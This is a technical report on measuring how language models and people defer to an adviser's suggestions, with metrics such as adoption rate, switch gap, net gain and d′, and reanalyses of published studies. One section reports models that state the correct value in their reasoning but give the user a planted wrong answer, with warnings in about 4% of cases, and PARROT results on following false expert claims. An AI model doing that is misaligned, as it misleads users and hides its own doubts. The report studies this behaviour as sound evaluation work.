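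The prompt with the label also contained an attempt number and a rearranged block of text, so these numbers do not isolate the label's effect. The label is the most likely cause because the revision notice alone changed very little, but confirming this would require testing a prompt with the same block and no label.

The other limitation is that no condition showed a correct label, which matters more to anyone deciding whether to show labels. The classifier was right on 219 samples, about half, and GPT-4.1 got 52 of those wrong on its own. Seeing the correct label might have fixed many of them. The experiment measures the harm from wrong labels for one model in one domain, but it can't show whether GPT-4.1 would do better or worse with the classifier's actual output.

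### Adopting errors from tools

When every suggestion in an experiment is wrong, researchers often report an *adoption rate*:

adoption rate = final answers that contain the planted error / cases in which the planted error reached the receiver

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the follow rate on incorrect suggestions, under another name, for 14 language models working as agents (models that can call a tool and use its output). The researchers altered the tool outputs in three tasks. For 418 factual questions, they edited web search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. In a summarising task, a second language model (a "sub-agent") supplied summaries of papers and novels in which one main claim was false. For 300 arithmetic problems, a code executor returned numbers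 that were too large or too small, and half of them also had the sign reversed.

They then recalculated adoption using only the items that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption, all items | Adoption, items answered correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
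| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Yang and colleagues call the last column the "override rate", meaning that the tool's answer replaces the model's. This report uses "override" for the opposite case, where the model's final answer differs from the suggestion. A high "override rate" in their tables therefore means that the model followed many wrong suggestions.

The last column is better evidence of misplaced deference than the one before it, because a model that doesn't know an answer has good reason to accept what a search returns. The planted search answers were also values that had once been correct or were easy to confuse with the right one, so a model with old training data might have given some of them anyway. Neither concern matters much for arithmetic. The models solved most of the problems alone and would hardly ever have produced the particular corrupted number without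 seeing it, so the adoption rate for the code executor is already close to induced following. The models did badly on those problems, giving up about a third of the answers they could get right.

But a correct unaided answer may be a guess. In an additional test, seven models answered four-option questions about long documents they could not read, with a sub-agent's report as their only source. Without the report they got 40.3% right, and some of those answers must have been guesses. With a falsified report, they adopted its answer in 94.7% of all cases and in 91.9% of the cases they had got right without a report. With an accurate report, they were right 99.2% of the time. The 91.9% is weak evidence of poor judgement, because a model that has not seen the document has little basis for rejecting the report.

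#### How the planted error affects the rate

Adoption also depends heavily on how plausible the error is. When the search results contained the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, mean adoption fell from 68.0% to 12.6%. With invented names and absurd numbers, mean adoption was 36.9%. In arithmetic, models adopted 56.3% of the smaller errors that kept the correct sign and 14.7% of errors that reversed it. Adoption rates can therefore be compared between models only when the models are tested on the same errors.

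How the error reaches the model can matter as much. In a comparison of six models, mean adoption of wrong arithmetic results was 40.2% when the code executor returned them and 1.8% when the user stated them in the prompt. For search results, the difference was small (75.4% and 77.4%). The conditions also differed in whether the model could use a tool, so the wording of the source is not the only possible cause. Even so, if a receiver fetches the classifier's label through a tool, a test with the label typed into the prompt may give a different follow rate.

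#### When the denominator changes between conditions

The tool experiments don't all use the same denominator. For search, Yang and colleagues counted only runs in which the planted answer reached the model. For arithmetic, they counted every scheduled run, including failed ones. The 68.0% for search and 35.5% for arithmetic are therefore not quite comparable, and the model may look more cautious with code than it is because some runs never delivered a corrupted number.

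The denominator can change even within one tool. When GPT-5.4-mini was instructed to compare search results with its prior knowledge, its adoption rate appeared to fall from 72.0% to 56.1%. But the instruction also changed which questions led the model to a corrupted result. On the 316 questions where it encountered a corrupted result under both prompts, adoption fell from 70.2% to 67.1%. Another 85 questions entered the count only under the new instruction, and the model adopted the error on 13 of them. Adding those questions accounted for most of the 16-point improvement. Putting a fixed suggestion in the prompt avoids this problem, as long as the analyst treats failed replies the same way in both conditions.

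#### What the reasoning traces add

A follow rate counts an adopted suggestion the same way whether or not the model's reasoning showed doubt about it first. Yang and colleagues looked for doubt in the final reasoning of six models in runs where the model adopted the error. The clearest evidence comes from two Qwen models, whose full reasoning is visible. In arithmetic, their reasoning included some mention of a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of these runs, and the correct value appeared before the wrong answer in 73.0% and 64.2%. For the GPT models, the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning, and a conflict appeared in at most 13.8% of these runs in arithmetic. The lower figures may reflect what the summaries leave out.

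The models rarely mentioned their doubts to the user. Across search and arithmetic, 4.2% of the final answers that contained an error included a warning, or 1.5% without Muse-Glimmer-30B, which gave warnings unusually often. The "conflict" category is broad and includes remarks about rounding and formatting as well as doubts about the value. But when a model writes down the right number and then reports the wrong one, the cause is plainly not a lack of ability. Logs should keep the model's reasoning where it is available, because it can help show whether the model noticed the problem. If it did, a clearer instruction about disagreements might reduce such errors. If it didn't, the model would need better evidence or a better adviser.

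The 14 models were mostly small or medium-sized. Yang and colleagues also ran the search test on 90 questions with four larger models: Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. These models adopted between 48.9% and 59.3% of plausible errors, and between 33.3% and 40.0% when counting only questions they had answered correctly without searching.

### The rates side by side

| Rate | Denominator | Running example | Mistake it invites |
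|---|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | All items | 89% | Treating labels the receiver would have chosen anyway as deference |
| Follow rate on correct suggestions | All correct suggestions | 93.75% | Crediting the adviser with answers the receiver already had |
| Follow rate on incorrect suggestions, or adoption rate | All incorrect suggestions that reached the receiver | 70% | Blaming the adviser for mistakes the receiver makes unaided |
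| Adoption on items answered correctly unaided | Incorrect suggestions on items the receiver had right | 40% | Assuming that every correct unaided answer was knowledge and not a guess |
| Switch rate | Items where the unaided answer and the suggestion differ | 63.3% | Reading a high rate as gullibility when most of the disputed suggestions may be right |
| Induced following | Same items with and without the suggestion | 18.75 points on correct suggestions, 20 on incorrect | Reading a small figure as resistance when the receiver had little room to move |

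## Changed decisions, their success rate and net gain

To find out whether the adviser's labels help, an analyst has to compare the final answers with the *default*, the labels the company would otherwise have used. The default can be either the receiver's unaided answers or the adviser's labels. A *rescue* is a change from a wrong default to a right final answer, and a *regression* is a change from a right default to a wrong final answer. The *success rate* is the share of changes that are rescues. *Net gain* is rescues minus regressions, divided by the total number of items.

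| Running example | Default: unaided answer | Default: adviser's label |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the default | 70% | 80% |
| Changes | 190 switches | 110 overrides |
| Rescues | 150 | 60 |
| Regressions | 40 | 50 |
| Success rate | 78.9% | 54.5% |
| Net gain | 11 points | 1 point |

Both columns describe the same 1,000 final answers. The two models disagree on 300 messages, and the receiver switches to the suggestion on 190 of these and overrides it on the other 110. The 50 regressions in the last column are messages on which the adviser was right but the receiver kept its own wrong label. They don't appear in the middle column because the receiver didn't change its label.

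The right default is whatever the company would do without the combination. If it already uses the classifier and is considering adding a language model, the gain is 1 point. If it already uses the language model and is considering adding the classifier's labels to the prompt, the gain is 11 points. In the first case, it is true that 79% of the switches were right, but reporting only that figure would make the language model's contribution seem much larger than it is.

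### The net-gain identity

Accuracy rises by one item for each rescue and falls by one for each regression. Multiplying and dividing by the number of changes gives

change in accuracy = (changes / all items) × (rescues / changes − regressions / changes)

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) uses this form to separate how often a method changes the default from how good the changes are. In the running example, the net gain is 0.19 × (0.789 − 0.211) = 0.11 for switches and 0.11 × (0.545 − 0.455) = 0.01 for overrides. The form also fits the three receivers described earlier that all reached 81%. They switched on 110, 190 and 290 messages with success rates of 100%, 78.9% and 69.0%, and each gained 11 points over its unaided answers.

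The formula follows from counting cases, so it holds for any two sets of predictions, including those in *Beyond the Vote*, where the language models never saw the classifier's label. On its Credit G data set, Gemma3-12B and the nearest-neighbour classifier both scored 73.60%. The language model alone was right on 4.80% of all cases, and the classifier alone was right on another 4.80%. The formula can therefore check whether the reported counts and accuracies are consistent, but it can't show why two sets of labels differ.

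With two classes, every change is either a rescue or a regression, so accuracy rises only if the success rate exceeds 50%. With three or more classes, a change can also replace one wrong label with another, so accuracy can rise even with a success rate below 50%, as long as rescues outnumber regressions. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) gives a full breakdown for a procedure that sometimes replaces the most common answer among a model's sampled solutions. With a Qwen model, the procedure changed 119 answers: 63 from wrong to right, 29 from right to wrong and 27 from wrong to wrong. The success rate was 53%, yet there were more than twice as many rescues as regressions. With two classes, the same success rate would mean that rescues barely outnumbered regressions.

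The procedure also preserved 99.19% of the answers that had been right, but it changed only 2.44% of all answers, and a procedure that changed nothing would preserve 100%. Its net gain was about 0.7 points.

The gain can never exceed the rate of change, because that would require more rescues than changes. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) illustrates how many predictions can change for a given gain, using the example of a company that replaces a 90% accurate classifier with a 91% accurate one. If the new classifier keeps every right answer, only 1% of predictions change. If the two classifiers never get the same item wrong, 19% change, with 10 rescues and 9 regressions per 100 items. The gain is 1 point in both cases, but the success rate is 100% in the first and 53% in the second.

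A high success rate also means little when there are few changes. In a side experiment by Ma and Zhang on four-option science questions, one method changed 13 answers and all 13 were rescues, but the gain was only 1.6 points because there were 792 sets of sampled answers. Those sets covered 198 questions, four sets each, so the 13 rescues may come from fewer than 13 questions.

### Why an accurate default is hard to improve

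The 40 regressions from the unaided answers in the running example are 4% of all items, 5.7% of the 700 items the receiver had right, and 21.1% of its switches. Published papers use all three denominators. Satla and Nagaraj divide by all matched pairs of answers, and Ma and Zhang divide by the changes. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) divides by the answers that were right at first and calls the result the harm rate. Its recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that became right, here 150/300 or 50%. These two rates give the gain in another form:

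change in accuracy = (1 − default accuracy) × recovery rate − default accuracy × harm rate

For the running example this is 0.30 × 0.50 − 0.70 × 0.057, or 11 points again. A small harm rate can cancel a large recovery rate when the default is accurate, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose. With the same two rates, the gain would disappear at a default accuracy of about 90%, and at a default accuracy of 95% the receiver would lose 2.9 points. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) points out that at a 95% baseline, no recovery rate can make up for a harm rate above 1/19, or 5.3%. The example's harm rate of 5.7% is above that limit, so even a receiver that fixed all its errors would lose accuracy.

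The rates may change when the default improves. In one experiment in *Correction and Corruption*, a model solved problems again after seeing another model's worked solution. Swapping the models' roles changed both rates as well as the baseline, so the rates are specific to the pair of models, their roles and the task.

Some papers narrow the denominator further. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) studies how models revise their answers after seeing several peers' answers. It calculates the harmful revision rate only on initially right answers where at least one peer was wrong, because otherwise the model has no wrong answer to adopt. The closest rate in the running example is the receiver's 40% switch rate on messages where only the receiver was right. Replacing 5.7% with 40% in the formula above would turn the gain into a large loss.

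### SuperICL and a check on its numbers

Xu and colleagues tested SuperICL in 2023 with GPT-3.5 as the receiver. The adviser was RoBERTa-Large, a smaller language model that they had trained as a classifier for each task. GPT-3.5's prompt contained 32 training examples before the test item, each with RoBERTa's label, RoBERTa's confidence and the reference label.

One test item was a review that praised a film's last 45 minutes by saying that no recent fantasy adventure had matched them. RoBERTa labelled it negative with a confidence of 0.54. GPT-3.5 correctly changed the label to positive. When asked for an explanation, it suggested that the word "no" could make the sentence look negative.

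The researchers treated the label from RoBERTa, the adviser, as the default and counted it as overridden when the final label differed. They reported these counts for three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI), whether a film review is positive or negative (SST-2), and whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC). The last column applies the net-gain identity to the two columns before it.

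| Task | RoBERTa alone | With GPT-3.5 | Reported gain | Labels overridden | Overrides that were right | Gain implied by the overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 88.68% | 89.31% | 0.63 points | 0.22% | 81.81% | At most 0.18 points |
| SST-2 | 96.44% | 96.79% | 0.35 points | 0.23% | 100% | 0.23 points |
| MRPC | 83.09% | 86.03% | 2.94 points | 12.50% | 64.71% | 3.68 points |

In all three rows, the override percentages are inconsistent with the accuracies. On MNLI, GPT-3.5 overrode only 0.22% of the labels, so accuracy could not have risen by 0.63 points. The standard test sets for SST-2 and MRPC are small enough to reconstruct the counts. On SST-2, the percentages fit 2 overrides among 872 sentences, both right, but the accuracies imply a gain of 3 sentences. On MRPC, the percentages fit 51 overrides among 408 pairs, 33 right and 18 wrong. That would be a gain of 15 pairs, but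 the accuracies imply a gain of 12.

The paper does not explain the discrepancy. Most likely, the override counts and the accuracies come from different runs. Xu and colleagues repeated each test with five random selections of training examples, but none of the five accuracies they list for each task fits its override counts. The MNLI row may instead describe the benchmark's second test set, called "mismatched", which is made from other kinds of text. Accuracy on that set rose from 89.47% to 89.61%, a gain of 0.14 points. The override percentages fit 18 right and 4 wrong changes, and a net gain of 14 among the set's 9,832 items is also 0.14 points.

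All five selections of examples beat RoBERTa on MRPC, by 1.2 to 4.9 points, and the discrepancies don't overturn that main result. But they make the override table poor evidence of how GPT-3.5 chose its overrides. The perfect success rate on SST-2 is probably based on two sentences.

#### What happened without the confidence scores

The researchers also removed parts of the prompt one at a time. Without RoBERTa's confidence scores, accuracy on MRPC fell to 83.09%, the same as RoBERTa's alone. They concluded that GPT-3.5 needed the scores to decide when to override. This is plausible, since it mostly overrode labels that came with low confidence. But GPT-3.5 may still have overridden some labels without the scores, since equal numbers of rescues and regressions would leave accuracy unchanged. The result also came from a single run, and the choice of training examples alone moved accuracy on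 MRPC by up to 3.7 points, more than the 2.9-point drop from removing the scores. Keeping the scores but removing the training examples left accuracy at 83.59%, so most of the gain seems to have needed both the scores and the examples.

SuperICL also shows how much the net gain can depend on which model is the default. On MRPC, GPT-3.5 scored only 60.05% when its prompt had the training examples but none of RoBERTa's labels. The combination scored 26 points more than GPT-3.5 alone and 3 more than RoBERTa. On ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool models like RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored 30.8%, GPT-3.5 alone 54.7% and the combination 47.4%. The combination was 16.7 points better than RoBERTa but 7.3 points worse than GPT-3.5 alone.

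GPT-3.5 added less when the model supplying the labels was more accurate. When Xu and colleagues replaced RoBERTa with DeBERTa, which scored 90.44% on MRPC by itself, GPT-3.5 raised accuracy to 90.93%, a net gain of two correctly labelled pairs.

#### A gain that depends on unusable replies

A similar check changes the main result of *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026). Two image classifiers each assigned 252 leaf photographs to one of 27 classes per photograph, and two small language models that accept images received each photograph with both labels. The better classifier scored 63.9%, and one of the language models, Gemma 4 E4B, scored 68.5%, an apparent gain of 4.6 points.

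But Gemma returned a usable diagnosis for only 238 of the photographs (94.4%), and the 68.5% excludes the other 14. It was right on 163 photographs, compared with 161 for the classifier, which is a gain of 0.8 points if the unusable replies count as wrong. If the software used the classifier's label for those 14 photographs instead, the gain would be larger, with one more correct diagnosis for each one the classifier got right.

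The same paper reports that Gemma was right in only 3 of the 22 cases where it rejected both classifiers' labels, and concludes that language models should choose between those labels and not propose their own. That success rate is probably too low. The paper groups Gemma's replies by which classifiers they agreed with, and the groups add up to all 252 photographs, so they must include the 14 for which Gemma gave no usable diagnosis. Those 14 replies can't agree with either classifier, so they are probably among the 22. If so, Gemma proposed its own diagnosis in only 8 cases and was right in 3 of them, and 8 cases are too few to support a general rule.

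### Replacing a majority vote

Ma and Zhang reported rescues, regressions and the rate of change together, which makes their results easier to interpret. They tested three open models (R1-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B) on 150 problems from five mathematics competitions. The default answer to each problem was the most common one among 16 responses from one model, the "base". They then collected eight more attempts and replaced the default if enough of them agreed on a different answer, with the minimum set at 5, 6, 7 or 8. These attempts came from the base itself, from running programs the base had written, or from another model, the "helper".

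They use "rescue" and "regression" as defined above, and their "rescue rate" is the success rate. An "override" is a change from the base model's answer to the alternative. When the alternative comes from a helper, an override corresponds to a switch in the running example, with the base as the receiver and the helper as the adviser. But a fixed rule decides whether to override, and the base model never sees the helper's answer. The experiment therefore measures how well that rule combines two models, not whether a language model defers sensibly.

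The table gives the share of answers changed, followed by the net gain in percentage points. Each helper row averages three pairs of models.

| Source of the eight attempts | 5 of 8 agree | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 1.0%, +0.74 | 0.1%, +0.15 | None | None |
| Programs by the same model | 5.0%, +2.15 | 3.9%, +2.59 | 3.3%, +2.52 | 1.8%, +1.70 |
| More accurate helper | 11.3%, +8.59 | 6.6%, +5.03 | 4.1%, +3.19 | 1.0%, +0.30 |
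| Less accurate helper | 4.7%, −1.19 | 3.5%, −0.67 | 1.6%, +0.22 | 0.5%, +0.52 |

The programs show why the gain alone is not enough. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 hardly changed the gain, but regressions fell from 0.67 per 100 cases to none, and rescues only from 2.81 to 2.59. At the lower threshold, about 56% of the changes were rescues, 13% were regressions and 30% replaced one wrong answer with another. With only two possible answers, a 56% success rate would have produced a gain of about 0.6 points instead of 2.15.

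If the attempts stay the same, raising the threshold can only remove changes, so a fall in regressions doesn't prove that the remaining changes are better. For more accurate helpers, the success rate fell from 84% to 54% when the threshold rose from 7 to 8. But the changes at the highest threshold came from only five problems, too few to show that unanimous answers are less reliable. For less accurate helpers, the intervals around the net gain include zero at every threshold.

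The largest gain came when Qwen3-30B, the strongest of the three models, helped R1-8B, the weakest. At a threshold of 5, accuracy rose by 14 points, from 69.6% to 83.6%. But Qwen3-30B alone scored 84.2% with 16 responses, and 84.0% with just the eight it had supplied as the helper. The 16 responses from R1-8B therefore used extra computation without any visible benefit. With gpt-oss-20b as the helper, R1-8B gained 7.1 points but still scored 4.7 points below gpt-oss-20b alone.

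Only gpt-oss-20b with help from Qwen3-30B scored higher than its more accurate helper. At a threshold of 5, it finished 1.8 points above Qwen3-30B alone, with an interval from −0.7 to 4.4 points, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit from combining models of similar strength. It also shows that a double-digit gain over the base can come entirely from moving towards a better model's answers.

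### When some errors cost more than others

Net gain counts every error equally, but a company may lose more by missing a complaint than by sending an ordinary message to the complaints team. Suppose the 110 overrides in the running example break down as follows.

| Override | Right | Wrong | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "complaint" to "other" | 50 | 30 | 62.5% |
| From "other" to "complaint" | 10 | 20 | 33.3% |

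The receiver removes 50 of the adviser's false alarms and adds 20, so the final answers contain 30 fewer. It also corrects 10 of the adviser's missed complaints and adds 30, so the final answers contain 20 more. Accuracy rises by 1 point, as before, but the company is worse off if a missed complaint costs more than 1.5 times as much as a false alarm. If it costs five times as much, the 20 extra missed complaints cost the same as 100 false alarms, and the company avoids only 30.

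The costs also change which overrides are worth keeping. A change pays on average if

success rate > cost of a regression / (cost of a regression + value of a rescue)

If a missed complaint costs five times as much as a false alarm, an override to "complaint" needs a success rate above 1/6, or 16.7%, because it risks a false alarm to recover a missed complaint. An override to "other" risks a missed complaint to remove a false alarm, so it needs a success rate above 5/6, or 83.3%. The company should therefore accept the overrides to "complaint", which are right a third of the time, and reject the overrides to "other", which are right 62.5% of the time. The experimenter should report rescues and regressions separately for each pair of labels so that a company can apply its own costs.

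A new mistake can also do more harm than an old one of the same kind. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied the effects of updating an image classifier. They called changes from right to wrong "negative flips" and used "regression" as software engineers do, for something that worked before an update and fails after it. Their example is photo software that is more accurate on average after an update but mislabels old photos it used to get right. Users notice those errors, and other software that relies on the labels may break.

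They also found that such flips are common even when accuracy barely changes. When they trained the same architecture twice, the error rates were 30.24% and 30.29%, yet the second model got 6.44% of the images wrong that the first had got right. Training the second model to stay close to the first where the first was right cut this to 2.35%, with an error rate of 30.47%. This method was slightly less accurate, but it was better overall if a regression counts for even 5% more than a rescue.

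This reasoning applies only to a default that people already rely on. If the company's staff are used to the classifier, the receiver's 60 rescues and 50 regressions are a net benefit only if a regression does less than 1.2 times as much harm as a rescue does good. A receiver that always followed the adviser would produce neither rescues nor regressions. If the company already used the language model instead, the 150 rescues and 40 regressions would be a net benefit as long as a regression did less than 3.75 times as much harm as a rescue did good.

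## The gap between following correct and incorrect suggestions

A useful receiver follows correct suggestions more often than incorrect ones. The simplest measure is the raw follow gap, which is the follow rate for correct suggestions minus the follow rate for incorrect ones. In the running example, it is 93.75% − 70%, or 23.75 percentage points. The gap has the same form as Youden's J, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. J is a test's hit rate (the share of sick people it flags) minus its false-alarm rate (the share of healthy people it flags). Here, following a correct suggestion is a hit and following an incorrect one is a false alarm. J is 1 if the receiver follows every correct suggestion and no incorrect one, and 0 if it follows both at the same rate.

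Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use the same zero point for people who receive AI advice. If someone can't tell right from wrong advice and follows a share *A* of it, they will on average follow that share of the correct advice and that share of the incorrect advice. On a two-class task with an adviser of accuracy *p*, this gives

expected accuracy = *A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*)

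The receiver in the running example follows 89% of the suggestions of an adviser with accuracy *p* = 80%. If it chose that 89% at random, its own accuracy would be 73.4%. Its actual accuracy is 81%, which is 7.6 points higher. This excess always equals 2*p*(1 − *p*) times the raw follow gap, here 0.32 × 23.75. For a given adviser, the gap therefore measures how well the receiver chose which suggestions to follow, separately from how many it followed.

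Schoeffer and colleagues also define a quality score that runs from 0, for the lowest accuracy possible at a given follow rate, to 1, for the highest. The running example scores 0.55. The score is harder to interpret than the gap because the result for random following changes with the follow rate. With this adviser, random following would score 0.5 at a follow rate of 50% and 0.2 at 89%, while the expected gap would be zero at both rates.

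### A large gap without any deference

The raw follow gap can be calculated without the receiver's unaided answers, but its main flaw is that it can't separate deference from agreement that would have happened anyway. Suppose a receiver ignores the suggestions on a two-class task and is right 80% of the time, whether or not the adviser is right. It will agree with 80% of the correct suggestions and 20% of the incorrect ones, since with two classes its wrong answers match the adviser's. The gap is 60 points, even though the receiver never defers. At 95% accuracy the gap would be 90 points, so a more accurate model can appear better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones even if it ignores them all.

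In the running example, before the receiver sees any suggestions, its answers match 75% of the correct ones and 50% of the incorrect ones, a gap of 25 points. Seeing the suggestions raises its accuracy by 11 points but reduces the gap to 23.75 points.

The gap fell because induced following was slightly larger on incorrect suggestions. The receiver had initially disagreed with a larger share of these, so it could switch to more of them. Accuracy still rose because there are four times as many correct suggestions as incorrect ones, while the gap weights both groups equally.

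In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem in experiments with people. They ask participants for a decision before showing them the advice, and leave out every case where the advice agrees with that decision.

### The switch gap and the two reliance ratios

Applying the same restriction to a language model gives the *switch gap*, which covers only the items where the unaided answer and the suggestion disagree:

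switch gap = switch rate on correct suggestions − switch rate on incorrect suggestions = 150/200 − 40/100 = 35 percentage points

A receiver that ignores suggestions, and whose answers don't change on their own, never switches and has a switch gap of zero.

The switch gap combines the two ratios from research on people: relative AI reliance (accepting correct advice, 75% in the running example) and relative self-reliance (keeping correct answers, 60%). On a two-class task, the second ratio is 1 minus the switch rate on incorrect suggestions, so

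switch gap = relative AI reliance + relative self-reliance − 1 = 0.75 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.35

Either ratio can mislead on its own. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person classified 16 reviews, saw a classifier's label for each, and could then change their answer. The researchers selected the reviews so that the classifier was right on half of them. Some participants saw only the label, and others also saw the words that had influenced the label.

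| Condition | AI reliance | Self-reliance | Implied switch gap | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 29.59% | 71.87% | 1.5 points | 55.50% | 53.94% |
| Label and highlighted words | 38.87% | 69.45% | 8.3 points | 53.85% | 56.30% |

People who saw only the label switched after about 30% of correct advice and 28% of incorrect advice. They were reluctant to switch at all, which produces high self-reliance without any ability to recognise errors. The researchers nevertheless interpret the self-reliance of 71.87% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice.

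The highlighted words seem to have helped, since the effect of advice on accuracy was about 4 points better with them (p = 0.02). The difference between the two switch gaps is less certain, since each ratio has a standard error of about 3 points.

The first row also shows that accuracy can fall even when the switch gap is positive. The participants were slightly more accurate than the advice they saw, so in more than half of the disagreements they were right and switching would replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

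### Sensitivity and criterion

The switch gap also depends on how willing the receiver is to switch at all. A prompt such as "change your answer only if you are certain" would probably lower both switch rates, and the gap could shrink even if the receiver were just as good at recognising correct suggestions.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, tries to separate a receiver's willingness to switch from its ability to tell correct and incorrect suggestions apart. It assumes that each disputed suggestion gives the receiver some evidence that the suggestion is right, and that the receiver switches when this evidence exceeds a threshold. Correct suggestions give more evidence on average, but the distributions of evidence for correct and incorrect suggestions overlap. *Sensitivity* (d′) is the distance between the means of these distributions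 in units of their spread. The *criterion* (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the means.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which uses the theory to study when language models act, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution. In the running example, z(0.75) is 0.674 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so d′ ≈ 0.93 and c ≈ −0.21. The negative criterion means the receiver leans towards switching. If the analyst counted rejecting an incorrect suggestion as the hit, d′ would stay the same but c would become +0.21, so the analyst has to state which convention they used.

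With the same d′ of 0.93 and a stricter criterion of 1, the receiver would switch on about 30% of correct suggestions and 7% of incorrect ones. The switch gap would fall from 35 points to 22, even though the receiver could still tell correct from incorrect suggestions equally well. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* similarly separates how likely people are to follow a recommendation from how well they can distinguish one case from another.

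The two measures can rank the same two receivers in opposite orders. The table below applies both measures to the three receivers described earlier that all finish with 81% accuracy.

| Receiver | Switches on correct suggestions | Switches on incorrect suggestions | Switch gap | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 110 of 200 | 0 of 100 | 55 points | 2.70 | 1.23 |
| Running example | 150 of 200 | 40 of 100 | 35 points | 0.93 | −0.21 |
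| Compliant | 200 of 200 | 90 of 100 | 10 points | 1.55 | −2.03 |

The compliant receiver has a smaller switch gap than the running example but a higher d′. It refuses only ten suggestions, and all ten are incorrect. In signal detection theory, this is evidence of good discrimination combined with a very low threshold.

That conclusion depends on very few items. The value of z is infinite for a rate of 0% or 100%, so the d′ values for the cautious and compliant receivers use a common correction that adds half an item to each count of switches and one item to each total. If the compliant receiver had refused two of the 200 correct suggestions, its d′ would have been about 1.0.

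The formulas also assume that the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread for correct and incorrect suggestions, and that the receiver applies one threshold to every message. One pair of switch rates can't test these assumptions, because a model with two parameters can always fit two numbers. I would therefore report the two switch rates first and use d′ to check whether a difference between two receivers could come from the threshold alone.

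### When a curve is better than one pair of rates

An analyst who can get the receiver's probability for each label can try more than one threshold for accepting a suggestion. For every disputed item, the analyst records the probability of the suggested label when the suggestion is in the prompt. Suppose these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6 for two correct suggestions, and 0.7 and 0.2 for two incorrect ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the receiver accepts both correct suggestions and one incorrect one. With a threshold of 0.8, it accepts only the correct suggestion with probability 0.9.

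Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives a *receiver operating characteristic* curve. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct suggestion scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Here the correct suggestion scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the area is 0.75. An area of 0.5 means no discrimination. If the assumptions behind d′ hold, the running example's d′ of 0.93 corresponds to an area of about 0.74.

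*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a pilot test in which four commercial models judged whether a person or an AI had written short German chat messages. None of the models, with any of five prompts, labelled more than 16% of the AI-written messages as AI. But their confidence ratings differed greatly in how well they separated AI-written from human-written messages, which the labels alone don't show. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.69 and 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the prompt, and between 0.20 and 0.34 for GPT-5.4-mini. Opus could often rank the messages correctly even though it rarely answered "AI", whereas GPT-5.4-mini mostly ranked them the wrong way round. Laubrock points out that a strict criterion for answering "AI" can't explain performance below chance, because moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the messages.

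A curve is most useful when the switch rates are close to 0% or 100%, or when the analyst wants to compare prompts that make the receiver more or less willing to switch. It also helps if the company can choose its own threshold, for example by accepting a switch only when the suggested label has a probability above 0.8. If the company will use the receiver's final labels as they are, the pair of switch rates at that setting matters instead, because a receiver with a good curve can still have a badly placed threshold.

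Label probabilities may be uninformative for models that reason at length before answering, because the reasoning has often settled the answer before the model writes the label. For these models, a better score is the fraction of repeatedly sampled answers that match the suggestion.

### Tests with only wrong suggestions

Many tests of deference show the receiver only wrong suggestions. They give a false-alarm rate but no hit rate, so the analyst can't calculate d′, the criterion or either gap. A receiver that weighs each suggestion and rejects it gets the same score as one that never takes advice.

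The *PARROT* benchmark (Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2026) tested 22 models from 2025 or earlier on the same 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice. The second time, the prompt included a supposed expert's claim that a randomly chosen wrong option was correct. Follow rates ranged from 3.6% for GPT-5 to 94.0% for Qwen 2.5-1.5B.

The researchers also published counts for eight types of outcome, which are enough to calculate how often each model switched. The last column of the table leaves out questions where the model had already chosen the suggested option without help.

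| Model | Follow rate | Suggestions followed | Already the unaided answer | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6% | 47 | 35 | 0.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.2% | 133 | 83 | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8% | 140 | 44 | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2% | 224 | 58 | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.4% | 240 | 135 | 9.0% |
| GPT-4 | 80.3% | 1,045 | 125 | 78.2% |

For GPT-5, 35 of the 47 "follows" were answers it had given before the expert's claim appeared. Chance would produce about 34, because GPT-5 got 101 questions wrong unaided, and a suggestion chosen at random from the three wrong options should match its answer about a third of the time. GPT-4o-mini has a higher follow rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash but a lower switch rate, because it made more unaided mistakes that happened to match the suggestion.

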